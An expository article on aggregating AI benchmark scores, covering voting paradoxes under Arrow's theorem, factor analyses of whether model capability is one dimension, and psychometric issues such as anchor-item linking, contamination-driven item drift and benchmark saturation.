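If scores on different tasks have no common unit, one could discard them and keep only each task's ranking of the AI models, but those rankings are hard to combine. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare the problem to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates.

Suppose agent A beats agent B on three tasks and loses to it on two, so A has the better mean rank. Adding a third agent, C, can reverse that order even if A's and B's results stay the same. If C comes last on the three tasks A wins and places between B and A on the other two, A's mean rank becomes 1.8 and B's stays at 1.6.

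| Agents compared | Order on three tasks | Order on two tasks | Mean rank of A | Mean rank of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A, B | B, A | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| A, B and C | A, B, C | B, C, A | 1.8 | 1.6 |

B now leads, although A's and B's results haven't changed. C does worse than B on every task, but on two tasks it beats A and pushes A down to third. B's developer could therefore take first place by releasing a weaker copy of B.

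Adding a model to a comparison can change the order of the models already in it. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked 15 older language models on world history questions by averaging their ranks for accuracy, speed and output length. When they added a Llama 2 model that was less accurate than all 15, Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, behind two models it had beaten. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

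Comparing agents two at a time prevents a third agent's results from changing which of the two wins. If A beats B on three tasks out of five, A wins that comparison however C performs. But the pairwise results can form a cycle. Suppose one task ranks the agents A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B on two of the three tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so there is no overall winner.

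Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule avoids all such trouble. With at least three systems and at least two tasks, no way of turning the tasks' rankings into an overall ranking can meet all four of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent ranking for every possible combination of task rankings.
- If every task ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each task orders A and B.
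- No single task always determines the overall order.

A rule that treats all tasks alike and all systems alike runs into difficulty with only three tasks. Since only the order of the two systems being compared may count, the rule must settle every two-to-one split in the same way. Siding with the majority can produce the circle above, and siding with the minority can produce it in reverse. The only other option is to call every such split a tie. This fails when the three tasks rank the systems A-B-C, C-A-B and A-C-B. C splits two to one with both A and B, so it ties with both, which means A and B must also tie, even though every task ranks A above B. Arrow showed that giving some tasks more influence doesn't solve the problem unless one task alone decides the ranking.

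### Why averages escape, and what they need

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to an average of raw scores, because the average uses more than rankings. A's average depends only on A's scores, so adding C can't change it. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) tested this on GLUE, an older language benchmark, by starting with two systems and adding others one at a time. New systems never changed the order of the existing systems under the plain average, but they changed it about eight times per run under a rule equivalent to mean rank. The choice of rule also moved the human baseline up by as many as 13 places.

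Averaging scores requires comparable units. Suppose agent A scores 70 on a coding test and agent B scores 60, while in a simulated business A earns \$4,000 and B earns \$5,000. Averaging the raw numbers gives 2,035 for A and 2,530 for B, so B leads. If the tester records the earnings in thousands of dollars, the averages are 37 for A and 32.5 for B, so A leads.

A common remedy is to rescale each test so that the worst system gets 0 and the best gets 1. A and B then tie, because each wins one test. But the result again depends on which other systems are included. If C scores 20 in coding and earns \$4,000, B leads A by 0.9 to 0.5. If C scores 60 and earns nothing, A leads B by 0.9 to 0.5. Fixed limits, such as 0% and 100%, avoid this dependence, though a percentage point may still be much easier to gain on one test than on another.

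Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, point out that a uniform average treats every item as equally valuable. In their model, the harm from a badly weighted benchmark depends on how well its items match what society values, how easily developers can improve on them and how much the results vary. Stating the weights openly answers part of the voting objection. A buyer who can say that an hour of legal work is worth two hours of data entry has the common unit that rankings lack, so Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out this weighting.

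### Diversity and agreement

Zhang and Hardt measured the diversity and instability of real benchmarks. They defined diversity as the disagreement between the tasks' rankings, from 0 when all tasks rank the models identically to 1 when the rankings look random. For benchmarks that use averages, they measured instability by how much the overall ranking could change if random answers replaced some of a task's correct ones. This noise shrinks the gaps between the models on that task but preserves their expected order. They used a program to search for the amounts of noise that would change the overall ranking most.

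Zhang and Hardt found that more diverse benchmarks were less stable. They tested benchmarks that use averages by adding noise, and benchmarks that count wins by adding weaker models. The correlation between diversity and the share of model pairs that changed order was 0.96 for the first group and 0.61 for the second. The worst noise reversed 12% of pairs on SuperGLUE, where models ranked similarly across most tasks, and 54% on the more varied Open LLM Leaderboard. This noise could leave 1% or less of a task's answers intact. When at least half had to remain, the leaderboard's figure fell to 13%.

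Part of this trade-off is arithmetic, because randomising 90% of a task's answers shrinks the gaps between systems on that task to a tenth, which affects the ranking just as cutting the task's weight to a tenth would. As the weighted-average formula showed, new weights can reverse the order of two systems only if each scores higher than the other on at least one task. Zhang and Hardt call the noise an irrelevant change, but someone who chose the weights to match a workload would consider a tenfold change in them highly relevant. Their experiments are more useful as a measure of how much a ranking depends on weights that nobody has justified.

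Gordienko and colleagues looked for situations in which majority comparisons give a consistent ranking after all. Their voters are measures such as accuracy and speed, though the same mathematics applies to tasks. They tested three conditions, each of which is sufficient:

- **Single-peaked rankings.** One can line up the systems, perhaps from small to large, so that each voter has a favourite and ranks systems lower the further they are from it on either side.
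- **Group-separable rankings.** Any set of systems splits into two groups that every voter keeps apart, with one whole group above the other, though voters may disagree about which group is better.
- **Near-agreement.** Any two voters disagree about at most one pair of systems.

The first two also require an odd number of voters. In one MMLU subject, a preview of GPT-4 Turbo ranked first on accuracy, GPT-3.5 on speed and GPT-4 on short output. The three rankings were still single-peaked when the models were ordered with GPT-4 in the middle. With each measure counting as one vote, GPT-4 beat each of the other models by two votes to one.

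In 46.5% of 3,486 combinations of models and measures, at least one condition held in all 57 subjects. Majorities always gave a consistent ranking with three measures of accuracy, but did so 81% of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. The accuracy measures were near-duplicates that differed mainly in how strictly they matched the answer's text, so their agreement is unsurprising. Most model sets were also small, and larger sets met the conditions less often.

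On OpenML, a separate collection of 80 datasets, only four met any of the conditions, but 40 still gave a consistent ranking. On 21 others, one model beat every rival, even though some of those rivals beat each other in a circle. For the remaining 19, Gordienko and colleagues suggest reporting the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. This group was shorter than the full list of models in 18 of the 19 cases. A tester can then choose from the group by what matters most for the job.

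However, a majority vote across tasks doesn't account for the size of each win. Agent A might beat agent B by one point on three tasks and lose by 30 points on the other two. A would win the vote, but B's average would be more than 11 points higher. If the points measure completed work of equal value, a buyer should choose B.

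## Is general capability one dimension?

Weights and voting rules matter only when tests rank the models differently. Researchers study how much real benchmarks agree by analysing tables of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.

### Correlations, components and factors

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between 17 benchmarks (15 by the count in its notes on method) and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. If scores follow a bell curve, two benchmarks in the same category would rank a random pair of models in opposite orders roughly 20% of the time, compared with roughly 25% for two in different categories. A coding test therefore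 predicts a model's rank in mathematics almost as well as another mathematics test does.

Principal component analysis summarises many columns with a few weighted sums. The first component is the weighted sum that varies most between models, given that the squares of the weights add up to one. The second is the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Suppose *k* benchmarks, rescaled to have the same spread, all have correlation *r* with one another, and *r* is positive. The first component then weights them equally, and its share of the total variance is

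$$\frac{1+(k-1)\,r}{k}.$$

If every pair among twelve benchmarks has a correlation of 0.79, the first component explains 81% of the variance. If the benchmarks are uncorrelated, it explains one twelfth, or 8%. A large first component therefore reflects the high correlations and adds no further evidence for a single ability.

Factor analysis separates what the benchmarks have in common from what is peculiar to each:

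$$x_{mb} = \lambda_{b1} f_{m1} + \lambda_{b2} f_{m2} + \dots + e_{mb}.$$

Here $x_{mb}$ is the score of model *m* on benchmark *b*, $f_{m1}$ is the model's level on the first factor, and the loading $\lambda_{b1}$ is how strongly the benchmark depends on that factor. The last term covers everything the benchmark doesn't share with the others, such as an odd answer format. Component analysis has no such term, so effects specific to one benchmark end up in the components. If one factor is enough, two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and their last terms should be uncorrelated.

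Analysts often use parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. They generate random tables of the same size as the real one and keep only the components that are larger than nearly all of those from the random tables. This doesn't determine how to describe the factors, because one general factor with several narrower ones can fit a table about as well as several correlated abilities with no general factor.

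### How large the first dimension is

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variance in the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. All its main weights are positive and fairly similar, so it resembles an ordinary average. Epoch AI filled in many missing scores using the most similar models, which may have raised the correlations somewhat.

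In more complete tables of benchmark results, a single dimension explains more of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed results from Artificial Analysis for 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 snapshot from the same company, with results on all twelve benchmarks for 96 configurations (models at particular reasoning settings). The first component explained 79% of the variance, and parallel analysis supported only one factor. Four of the benchmarks, including GDPval, imitate paid work or tool use, but they didn't form a separate factor.

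For comparison, a general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in people's cognitive test results (Ilić and Gignac, 2023, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*). By this measure, AI models have a stronger general factor than people do. However, the models in these tables range from very weak to very strong and span several years of rapid progress, which has no equivalent in a sample of people.

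### Signs of further dimensions

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis has positive weights on tests of agent tasks, such as operating a computer or playing the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights on two vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The component was only slightly larger than random data would produce, but it fits what was known about Anthropic, which had concentrated on coding agents and whose models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

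Item response theory can also include several abilities. With two, the chance of solving item *j* becomes

$$p_j = \sigma(a_{j1}\theta_1 + a_{j2}\theta_2 - b_j),$$

where $a_{j1}$ and $a_{j2}$ describe how strongly the item depends on each ability, and $b_j$ sets how hard it is. This model can represent the two agents that defeated the one-ability version. Give Agent A abilities of 1.39 in coding and −0.41 in office work, and Agent B 0.41 in both. If each item depends on only one of the abilities and $b_j$ is zero, A solves 80% of coding items and 40% of office items, and B solves 60% of each. On an item that depends half on each ability, A has a 62% chance and B a 60% chance.

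*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit AI laboratory Ai2, applies such a model to 100 open-weight models and over 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Without specifying which benchmark measured which ability, Ai2 found two main dimensions, which matched general reasoning and safety. Both reappeared whenever Ai2 repeated the analysis.

One safety benchmark, WildJailbreak, mixes the safety and reasoning dimensions. It contains 2,000 harmful requests, which a model should refuse, and 250 harmless ones that test whether it refuses too often. Results on the harmful requests were more closely related to safety, and results on the harmless ones to reasoning. A plain average over the items would give 89% both to a model that refused everything and to one that answered every harmless request but refused only seven-eighths of the harmful ones. BBQ, a test of social bias that developers usually count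 as a safety benchmark, had a correlation of 0.85 with reasoning and almost none with safety. A low BBQ score may therefore mean that a model confused the people in the question with one another.

BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of held-out answers, compared with 70% for a baseline that used the AI model's average score on each question's benchmark. Part of this gain presumably comes from estimating each question's difficulty, which a statistical model with a single ability dimension could also do. Ai2 found that the plain average was slightly better than BenchMIRT for ranking AI models on randomly held-out questions.

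The second dimension also results partly from Ai2's choice of benchmarks. Ten of the 16 were safety tests. In many of these the right response is to refuse, and whether a model refuses depends on how its developer trained it as well as on what it can do. The second dimension is good evidence that one number can't summarise both safety and reasoning, but it provides little evidence about whether coding, mathematics and office work require different abilities.

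### Three factors, one factor, eight factors

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, labelled reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Together they accounted for 82% of the variance, and no single factor accounted for more than 33%. The fit statistics were poor, as the authors expected with so few models. Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a general factor, plus a narrower one for knowledge and reading. Many of the 3,862 models they started with were slight variations on one another, so they removed near-copies by comparing names and other features. Larger samples that kept more of the variants gave similar results.

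Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the results of 60 models on 44 tasks. To decide how many factors to keep, they combined a target of 85% of the total variance with a rule that keeps any component with more variance than a single task. That rule is more lenient than parallel analysis, and a table of random numbers of the same size would produce more than a dozen such components. The count depends heavily on the rule, but some of the eight factors may still be real, and Maimon and colleagues found the structure stable when they changed the tasks and models.

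Parallel analysis can also miss real abilities. In Zhu's table, a second component needed 1.57 benchmarks' worth of variance to pass, but it had only 0.91. A real ability that affected only one or two of the twelve benchmarks could easily fall below that threshold. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the four economic benchmarks grouped together on one of them, but the factors were strongly correlated and the loadings were uncertain.

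### Abilities that leave no trace

The ADeLe Team point out that these methods miss any ability that every system has or none has, because identical results can't correlate with anything. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson gave a range of models 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. All 29 models in the final analysis failed the same 85 questions, so the researchers had to drop those questions. They might require an ability that every model lacks, but no analysis of these results could reveal it.

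On the remaining 428 questions, the eight subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variance in the main components. Models' estimated abilities in each of the four largest subjects correlated at 0.81 or higher with their overall ability. These results are reasonable evidence that the subject scores add little for these models. Sharma and colleagues also report that a general factor accounts for 99.8% of the common variance, but they calculated this figure from an IRT model that assumes a single ability, so it can't be used to test that assumption.

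Adding different kinds of test-takers can reveal a hidden dimension. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. A single scale can't rank the two groups correctly on both tests. An extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index that includes people therefore uses four abilities, which correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, work as an agent and older question-answering tests. Only 6% of the cells in its table of results are filled, and repeated fits produced different sets of abilities. The fits agreed only after the analysts assumed that experts are at least as good as non-experts at everything and that new versions of a model tend to improve on old ones. The four abilities are therefore one workable description of the data under those assumptions.

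### Models from different years

Suppose coding and office skills are unrelated among models of the same generation, and that scores on each vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. A new generation then arrives that is 30 points better at both. In a table with equal numbers of old and new models, the variance of each score is 225 from the gap between generations plus 25 from differences within them. Only the 225 is common to both skills, so the correlation is

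$$r = \frac{225}{225+25} = 0.9.$$

The first component has 95% of the variance, although coding scores reveal nothing about office skills to someone choosing between two new models.

Epoch AI warns that the wide range of models it compares affects its correlations. Its results for METR's time horizon cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

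One remedy is to predict each score from the model's release date and analyse what is left. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half the variation in the general factor. After the adjustment, the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the 95% interval for the drop was −5 to 33 points. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24 points. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) made the same adjustment for 19 models on five benchmarks, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. In both cases a dominant dimension remained. The adjustment may remove too much, because later models really are better.

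Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened as models have specialised. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024 onwards. But the groups had only eight and four models, respectively, so one unusual model could account for much of the change.

Arithmetic partly explains another of Krakauer's results. After he removed the first component from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between them became negative, which he interprets as specialisation beneath the general factor. But if the component weights the benchmarks equally, the remainders of each model's five scores must add up to zero, so a positive remainder on one benchmark requires a negative remainder on another. If the remainders also have equal variance, the average correlation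 among *k* of them is −1/(*k* − 1), which is −0.25 for five benchmarks and close to the −0.24 Krakauer found.

The correlations that remained after he removed only the time trend are more informative. They were 0.90 between school mathematics and short programming problems, 0.86 between competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and 0.47 between school mathematics and graduate-level science. This suggests that routine execution and harder reasoning are partly separate abilities, though the sample is again only 19 models.

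### Model size

Models with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) tend to do better on most tests, so a general factor could partly reflect model size. Kearns (2025) examined this in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. An ordinary factor analysis gave one factor that accounted for 72% of the common variance, and model size accounted for almost half the variation in that factor. After Kearns controlled for size, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

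Kearns then built a *structured capabilities model*, in which size affects several abilities and the abilities affect the scores. The model also puts the scores on a logistic scale, as IRT does. The dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors had 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. Kearns concludes that size produced the illusion of a general factor. But when Kearns changed only the scale and left size out, the shares were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor therefore disappeared because of the new scale, or the different factor solution that came with it. On held-out tasks, the structured model had a lower average error than a method based on principal components, but the difference was not statistically significant.

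The general factor could be real even if it is strongly related to model size. If larger models do better at many tasks because size improves something those tasks share, controlling for size removes part of the ability itself. A correlation of 0.48 also remained after controlling for size, so size can't explain all the agreement between the tasks.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, tested six possible structures on answers to individual questions from over 4,000 models and six benchmarks. They preferred a structure with a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark. It scored 0.95 at predicting held-out answers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A single general factor scored 0.90. A structure with six unrelated abilities also scored 0.95, but it described the correlations between the questions much less well. None of the structures explained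 all of those correlations.

In their analysis, the general factor rose steadily with model size, but most of the benchmark factors hardly did. The main exception was the factor for MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. Models trained for instructions and chat were much higher on the factor for following instructions. They were also lower, though less consistently, on the factor for MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries. Similarly, Burnell and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained to follow instructions were better at reasoning and worse at core language modelling. These comparisons of existing models are not experiments, but they suggest that a developer can improve one ability at the expense of another.

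Hardy and colleagues also divided the variance in benchmark scores by source. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks accounted for 43%. The model's submitter accounted for 9%, more than its architecture (4%) or its type of training and deployment (2%). The submitter effect probably reflects differences the leaderboard doesn't record, such as training data. When they re-ranked the models by the general factor, adjusting for submitter and training, the new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the old one. About 90% of models in the top 10% stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% remained in the top 1%.

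### Why the dimension exists, and when an order can reverse

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the same benchmark results. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability affects performance on apparently unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Psychologists have a similar dispute about human abilities. Krakauer explains that a general factor can be a sound statistical summary even if no single mental capacity causes it.

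When test items change to cover a new kind of work, a model's general score should carry over in the deep world, but in the contingent world it carries over only if developers have also trained their models for that work. Epoch AI considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent world, and considers developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries somewhat stronger evidence. It proposes testing a skill that developers haven't trained for and checking whether the results follow the general dimension. This is hard for outsiders to do because they don't know what the training data contained.

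Zhu's results show how far a general score can be trusted for work that resembles existing benchmarks. Zhu left out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted it from a single index, the average of the other eleven. The index explained 77% of the variance, with a typical error of 0.474 standard deviations, while three factors explained 81%. The three factors did better than the index with linear prediction methods, which were the most accurate, but worse with methods based on decision trees. The single index therefore misses some information, though not much on average.

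The same error has very different consequences for different pairs of models. If errors follow a bell curve and are independent, the difference between two models' errors has a standard deviation of 0.474 × √2 = 0.67. The chance that the model with the lower prediction actually scores higher is then:

| Gap between the two predictions, in standard deviations | Chance of a reversal |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% |
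| 1 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 23% |
| 0.25 | 35% |
| 0 | 50% |

About one in six of all pairs in such a table would reverse. A dominant first dimension therefore justifies using a general score to tell a strong model from a weak one, or to make a first guess at a missing result. The score helps little in choosing between the leading models of a given month, which usually have similar general scores. For example, GPT-6 Astra's early lead over Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's general index did not extend to software engineering. Maimon and colleagues show two models whose skill profiles differ widely despite ratings of 1322 and 1316 on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between answers.

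Adding a hundred old, weak models to the table would make the first dimension look larger but would not make it easier to choose between two new models. Zhu therefore recommends that buyers compare models released at about the same time, and that leaderboards keep reporting each benchmark separately.

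## Does the ability scale hold when benchmarks and models are replaced?

Buyers can follow Zhu's advice and compare only models released at about the same time. But an ability scale is also meant to compare a 2023 model with a 2026 one. That comparison depends on a chain of shared tests and shared models, and an error anywhere in that chain can be mistaken for progress.

### How anchor items connect two tests

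Test makers usually connect two versions of a test with anchor items, which appear in both. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) used questions from a pre-test as anchors to put two groups of students on one ability scale. One group took exams written by AI, and the other took exams made up of questions from standardised tests.

Suppose three anchors have difficulties of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1 on the old scale. The testers fit the new version separately and get −0.3, 0.0 and 0.6 for the same three items. Each difficulty is 0.5 lower because the new scale's arbitrary zero lies at 0.5 on the old one, not because the items have become easier. Adding 0.5 to every ability on the new scale therefore makes old and new systems comparable, so a new system with an ability of 1.0 has 1.5 on the old scale.

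Suppose the hardest anchor and its answer leak into the training data of the new systems. Those systems then solve it far more often, and its estimated difficulty on the new scale is −0.9 instead of 0.6.

| Anchor | Old scale | New scale | Shift | New scale after the leak | Shift after the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
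| Hard | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.9 | 2.0 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 1.0 |

The average shift is now 1.0, so the testers overrate every new system by 0.5. They give a system whose true ability is 1.5 a score of 2.0 and forecast that it will solve half the items at difficulty 2, when it will solve 38%. Even a new system that never saw the leaked item gets the extra 0.5, because the shift applies to the whole scale. The order of the new systems barely changes, so a leaderboard of current models would look normal. Only someone comparing new systems with old ones would be misled, because they would overestimate progress by half a unit.

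In this example, the testers could catch the error by checking the anchors one at a time. Two anchors give a shift of 0.5 and one gives 2.0, so the median shift is still correct. Comparing only the average and spread of the difficulties would not reveal it, because the spread happens to be the same before and after the leak. With thirty anchors, the same leak would shift the scale by only 0.05, but if a third of them leaked, the error would be 0.5 again. Leaks only make items easier, so these errors add up over several versions of a test instead of cancelling.

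Many AI benchmarks have no such link. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, replaced the questions in its Open LLM Leaderboard with harder ones. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) points out that this left no link between the ability estimates from the two versions. The BIG-Bench questions are partly comparable between the versions, so they could still provide a common scale.

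### Items that become easier

Psychometricians call a change in an item's difficulty or discrimination between one use of a test and the next *item drift*. It is a case of *differential item functioning*, in which two groups of test-takers with the same ability have different chances of solving an item:

$$P(x_j = 1 \mid \theta, \text{group 1}) \neq P(x_j = 1 \mid \theta, \text{group 2}).$$

An item drifts if it has become easier for new systems than their results on other items would suggest. Drift has to be judged at equal ability, because new systems are better than old ones and so solve most items more often.

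The groups can also be models from different developers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares each model's actual scores with the scores predicted by a statistical model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that includes images, the Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The estimated difficulty of either benchmark therefore depends partly on which developers' models were tested on it. The predictions were reasonably good for most benchmarks, accounting on average for 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 81% on those with more than 40.

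One cause of drift is contamination, meaning that test items or their answers were in a model's training data. This can happen by accident when people discuss a public benchmark on websites that developers later train on. Contamination improves a model's performance only on the leaked items, so the model is no better at the work the test is supposed to represent.

Another cause is training on the test task. A developer who wants a model to do well on a software repair test can train it on thousands of similar repairs without using any item from the test. This is legitimate, and the improvement is real for customers who need similar repairs. But it makes all the anchors easier. If practice makes every anchor 0.3 easier for the new systems, their relative difficulties stay the same, so checking them one at a time won't detect the change. The new systems' scores will then be 0.3 too high for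 any work that the practice doesn't help with.

Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks and that its index then overrates their models. It has some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If they do, the gap between open and closed models is wider than the index shows.

AI testers have an advantage over people who test students because they can give a new test to an old model. Unlike a student, who learns and forgets between exams, a stored model stays the same, and it can't have trained on items written after its release. If two old systems have abilities of 0.7 and 1.5 on the old scale and 0.2 and 1.0 on the new one, the shift is again 0.5, and a leaked anchor does no more harm than any other leaked item. The old models must still be available and must be able to solve some of the new items, because a test that they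 all fail completely provides no link between the scales.

### Few models and many items

Even without leaks, testers know the difficulty of each anchor only approximately. Each system that attempts an item contributes $p(1-p)$ of information about its difficulty, just as each item does about a system's ability. With 20 systems whose abilities equal the item's difficulty, the standard error is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{20 \times 0.25}} \approx 0.45.$$

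If ten of the systems are instead three units above the item and ten are three units below, each contributes only 0.045, and the standard error rises to 1.05. The strong systems nearly always solve the item and the weak ones nearly always fail, so their results give little information about where its difficulty lies between the two groups. If a different group of 20 systems took each version of the test, the shift calculated from three anchors would have a standard error of 0.37 in the first case and 0.86 in the second, compared with the error of 0.5 from the leak in the example. These figures assume that the testers already know every system's ability, but in practice they don't.

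AI benchmarks often have more questions than models, whereas school tests usually have far more test-takers than questions. The models also come in clusters, because developers release families of similar models and each generation is much stronger than the last. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) examined whether the usual programs for estimating abilities and difficulties work on such data. They took item properties and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, simulated results under three common IRT models, and checked how well four estimation methods recovered the values used to generate those results, across 18,000 simulation conditions.

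The four methods handle the unknown abilities differently:

- **Marginal maximum likelihood** estimates the item properties by averaging over an assumed distribution of abilities, usually a bell curve.
- **Markov chain Monte Carlo** draws many sets of values that are plausible given the results and reports their range. Epoch AI now uses a method of this type.
- **Variational inference** replaces that slow sampling with a search for a simpler distribution that comes close to the right one.
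- **A pseudo-Siamese neural network** learns to estimate the abilities and the item properties from the results, with one branch for the AI models and another for the items.

Jiang and colleagues found that classical methods can become infeasible on large benchmarks. Methods that can handle large tables can give wrong results for both the ranking of the models and the properties of the items when there are few models or when abilities don't follow a bell curve. The item errors are worrying because people often choose IRT for its item estimates, for instance to find flawed items or to pick a small subset that gives the same ranking as the full test.

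Kang's more favourable simulations measured only how well IRT recovered the order of the systems, and Kang thinks tests on real results are necessary. Neither set of simulations shows how well IRT performs when the difficulties drift between generations.

The danger probably varies between scales. The SWE-bench table is a concern because it has only 134 systems for 500 items. Epoch AI's index is safer in this respect because it has several models for every benchmark difficulty it estimates. The neural method originally gave only single best estimates, but *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) adds approximate uncertainty, so readers can at least see when a ranking rests on too little data.

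### How the choice of benchmarks changes the index

Epoch AI's index treats each benchmark as one item, so a model's score depends on how developers divide their tests into benchmarks. Suppose a model's coding results correspond to 160 points and its office results to 150, and both benchmarks are equally steep and noisy. The model's score is then about 155. If the coding benchmark's developers publish it as two similar halves, the score rises to about 157, because coding now counts twice. A method that used results on individual test items would avoid this, since each item would still count once. Few developers split a benchmark deliberately, but publishing many similar coding tests has the same effect.

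New benchmarks cause a different problem, because a score near zero is consistent with very different difficulties. A score of 2% means that $\alpha_b(C_m - D_b) \approx -3.9$, where $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope, $C_m$ is the model's capability and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. If the benchmark is as steep as the ARC-AGI puzzles, with a slope of 0.21, its difficulty is 19 points above the model's capability. If it is as shallow as WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, the gap is 49 points. The results can't show which slope is right until some models reach the steep part of the curve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives this as a reason to suspect that the newest estimates are too high.

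This makes the index least reliable where people watch it most closely. The first model to do well on a new benchmark may get too much credit if the benchmark's fitted difficulty is too high. That model's result is then used to update the difficulty estimate, which can change again when other developers catch up.

### Saturation at the top of the scale

Even the hardest benchmarks can become easy for new models quickly. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its most difficult set of mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. The technology news site QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

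At a success rate of 97.6%, $p(1-p)$ is 0.023, compared with 0.25 at 50%, so the test gives less than a tenth as much information about GPT-6 Astra as about a model that solves half the problems. Epoch AI's current method has the same property, because its formula for the noise in benchmark scores also depends on $p(1-p)$. With the same slope and the same amount of noise, a model's place on the index is about 3.3 times as uncertain at a score of 97.6% as at 50%.

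One more correct answer raises the implied capability much more near the top of a test's range than in the middle. Suppose a test has the same slope as ARC-AGI and 42 equally hard problems, so 41 right answers give a score of 97.6%. Solving 22 problems instead of 21 raises the implied capability by half a point, while solving 41 instead of 40 raises it by 3.4 points. Solving all 42 implies unlimited capability. By comparison, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were five points apart on the index.

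Errors in the answer key also matter much more near the top. If 2% of the answers in the key are wrong, the highest achievable score is 98%, and a model with 97.6% has solved 99.6% of what it could solve. Correcting for this adds more than eight points to the capability implied by that one test. For a model that scores 50%, the same correction adds only 0.2 points. Some IRT models include such a ceiling, $d_j$, for every item:

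$$p_j = c_j + (d_j - c_j)\,\sigma\big(a_j(\theta - z_j)\big).$$

In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this version with the neural method. According to *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, they found that mainstream benchmarks had too few hard items and many saturated ones, and were probably contaminated.

A saturated benchmark also can't link new models precisely to older ones, because the new models all solve it. Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. A benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope stays in that range while capability rises by about 21 points. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that leading models gained 16 or 17 points per year after April 2024. At that pace, the benchmark would stay in range for about 15 months, or less than eight months at twice the pace. A benchmark with WeirdML's shallower slope would stay in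 range for 55 points.

The problem extends beyond mathematics. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the capabilities AI developers use in their own research are also getting harder to measure.

### Anthropic's version of the index

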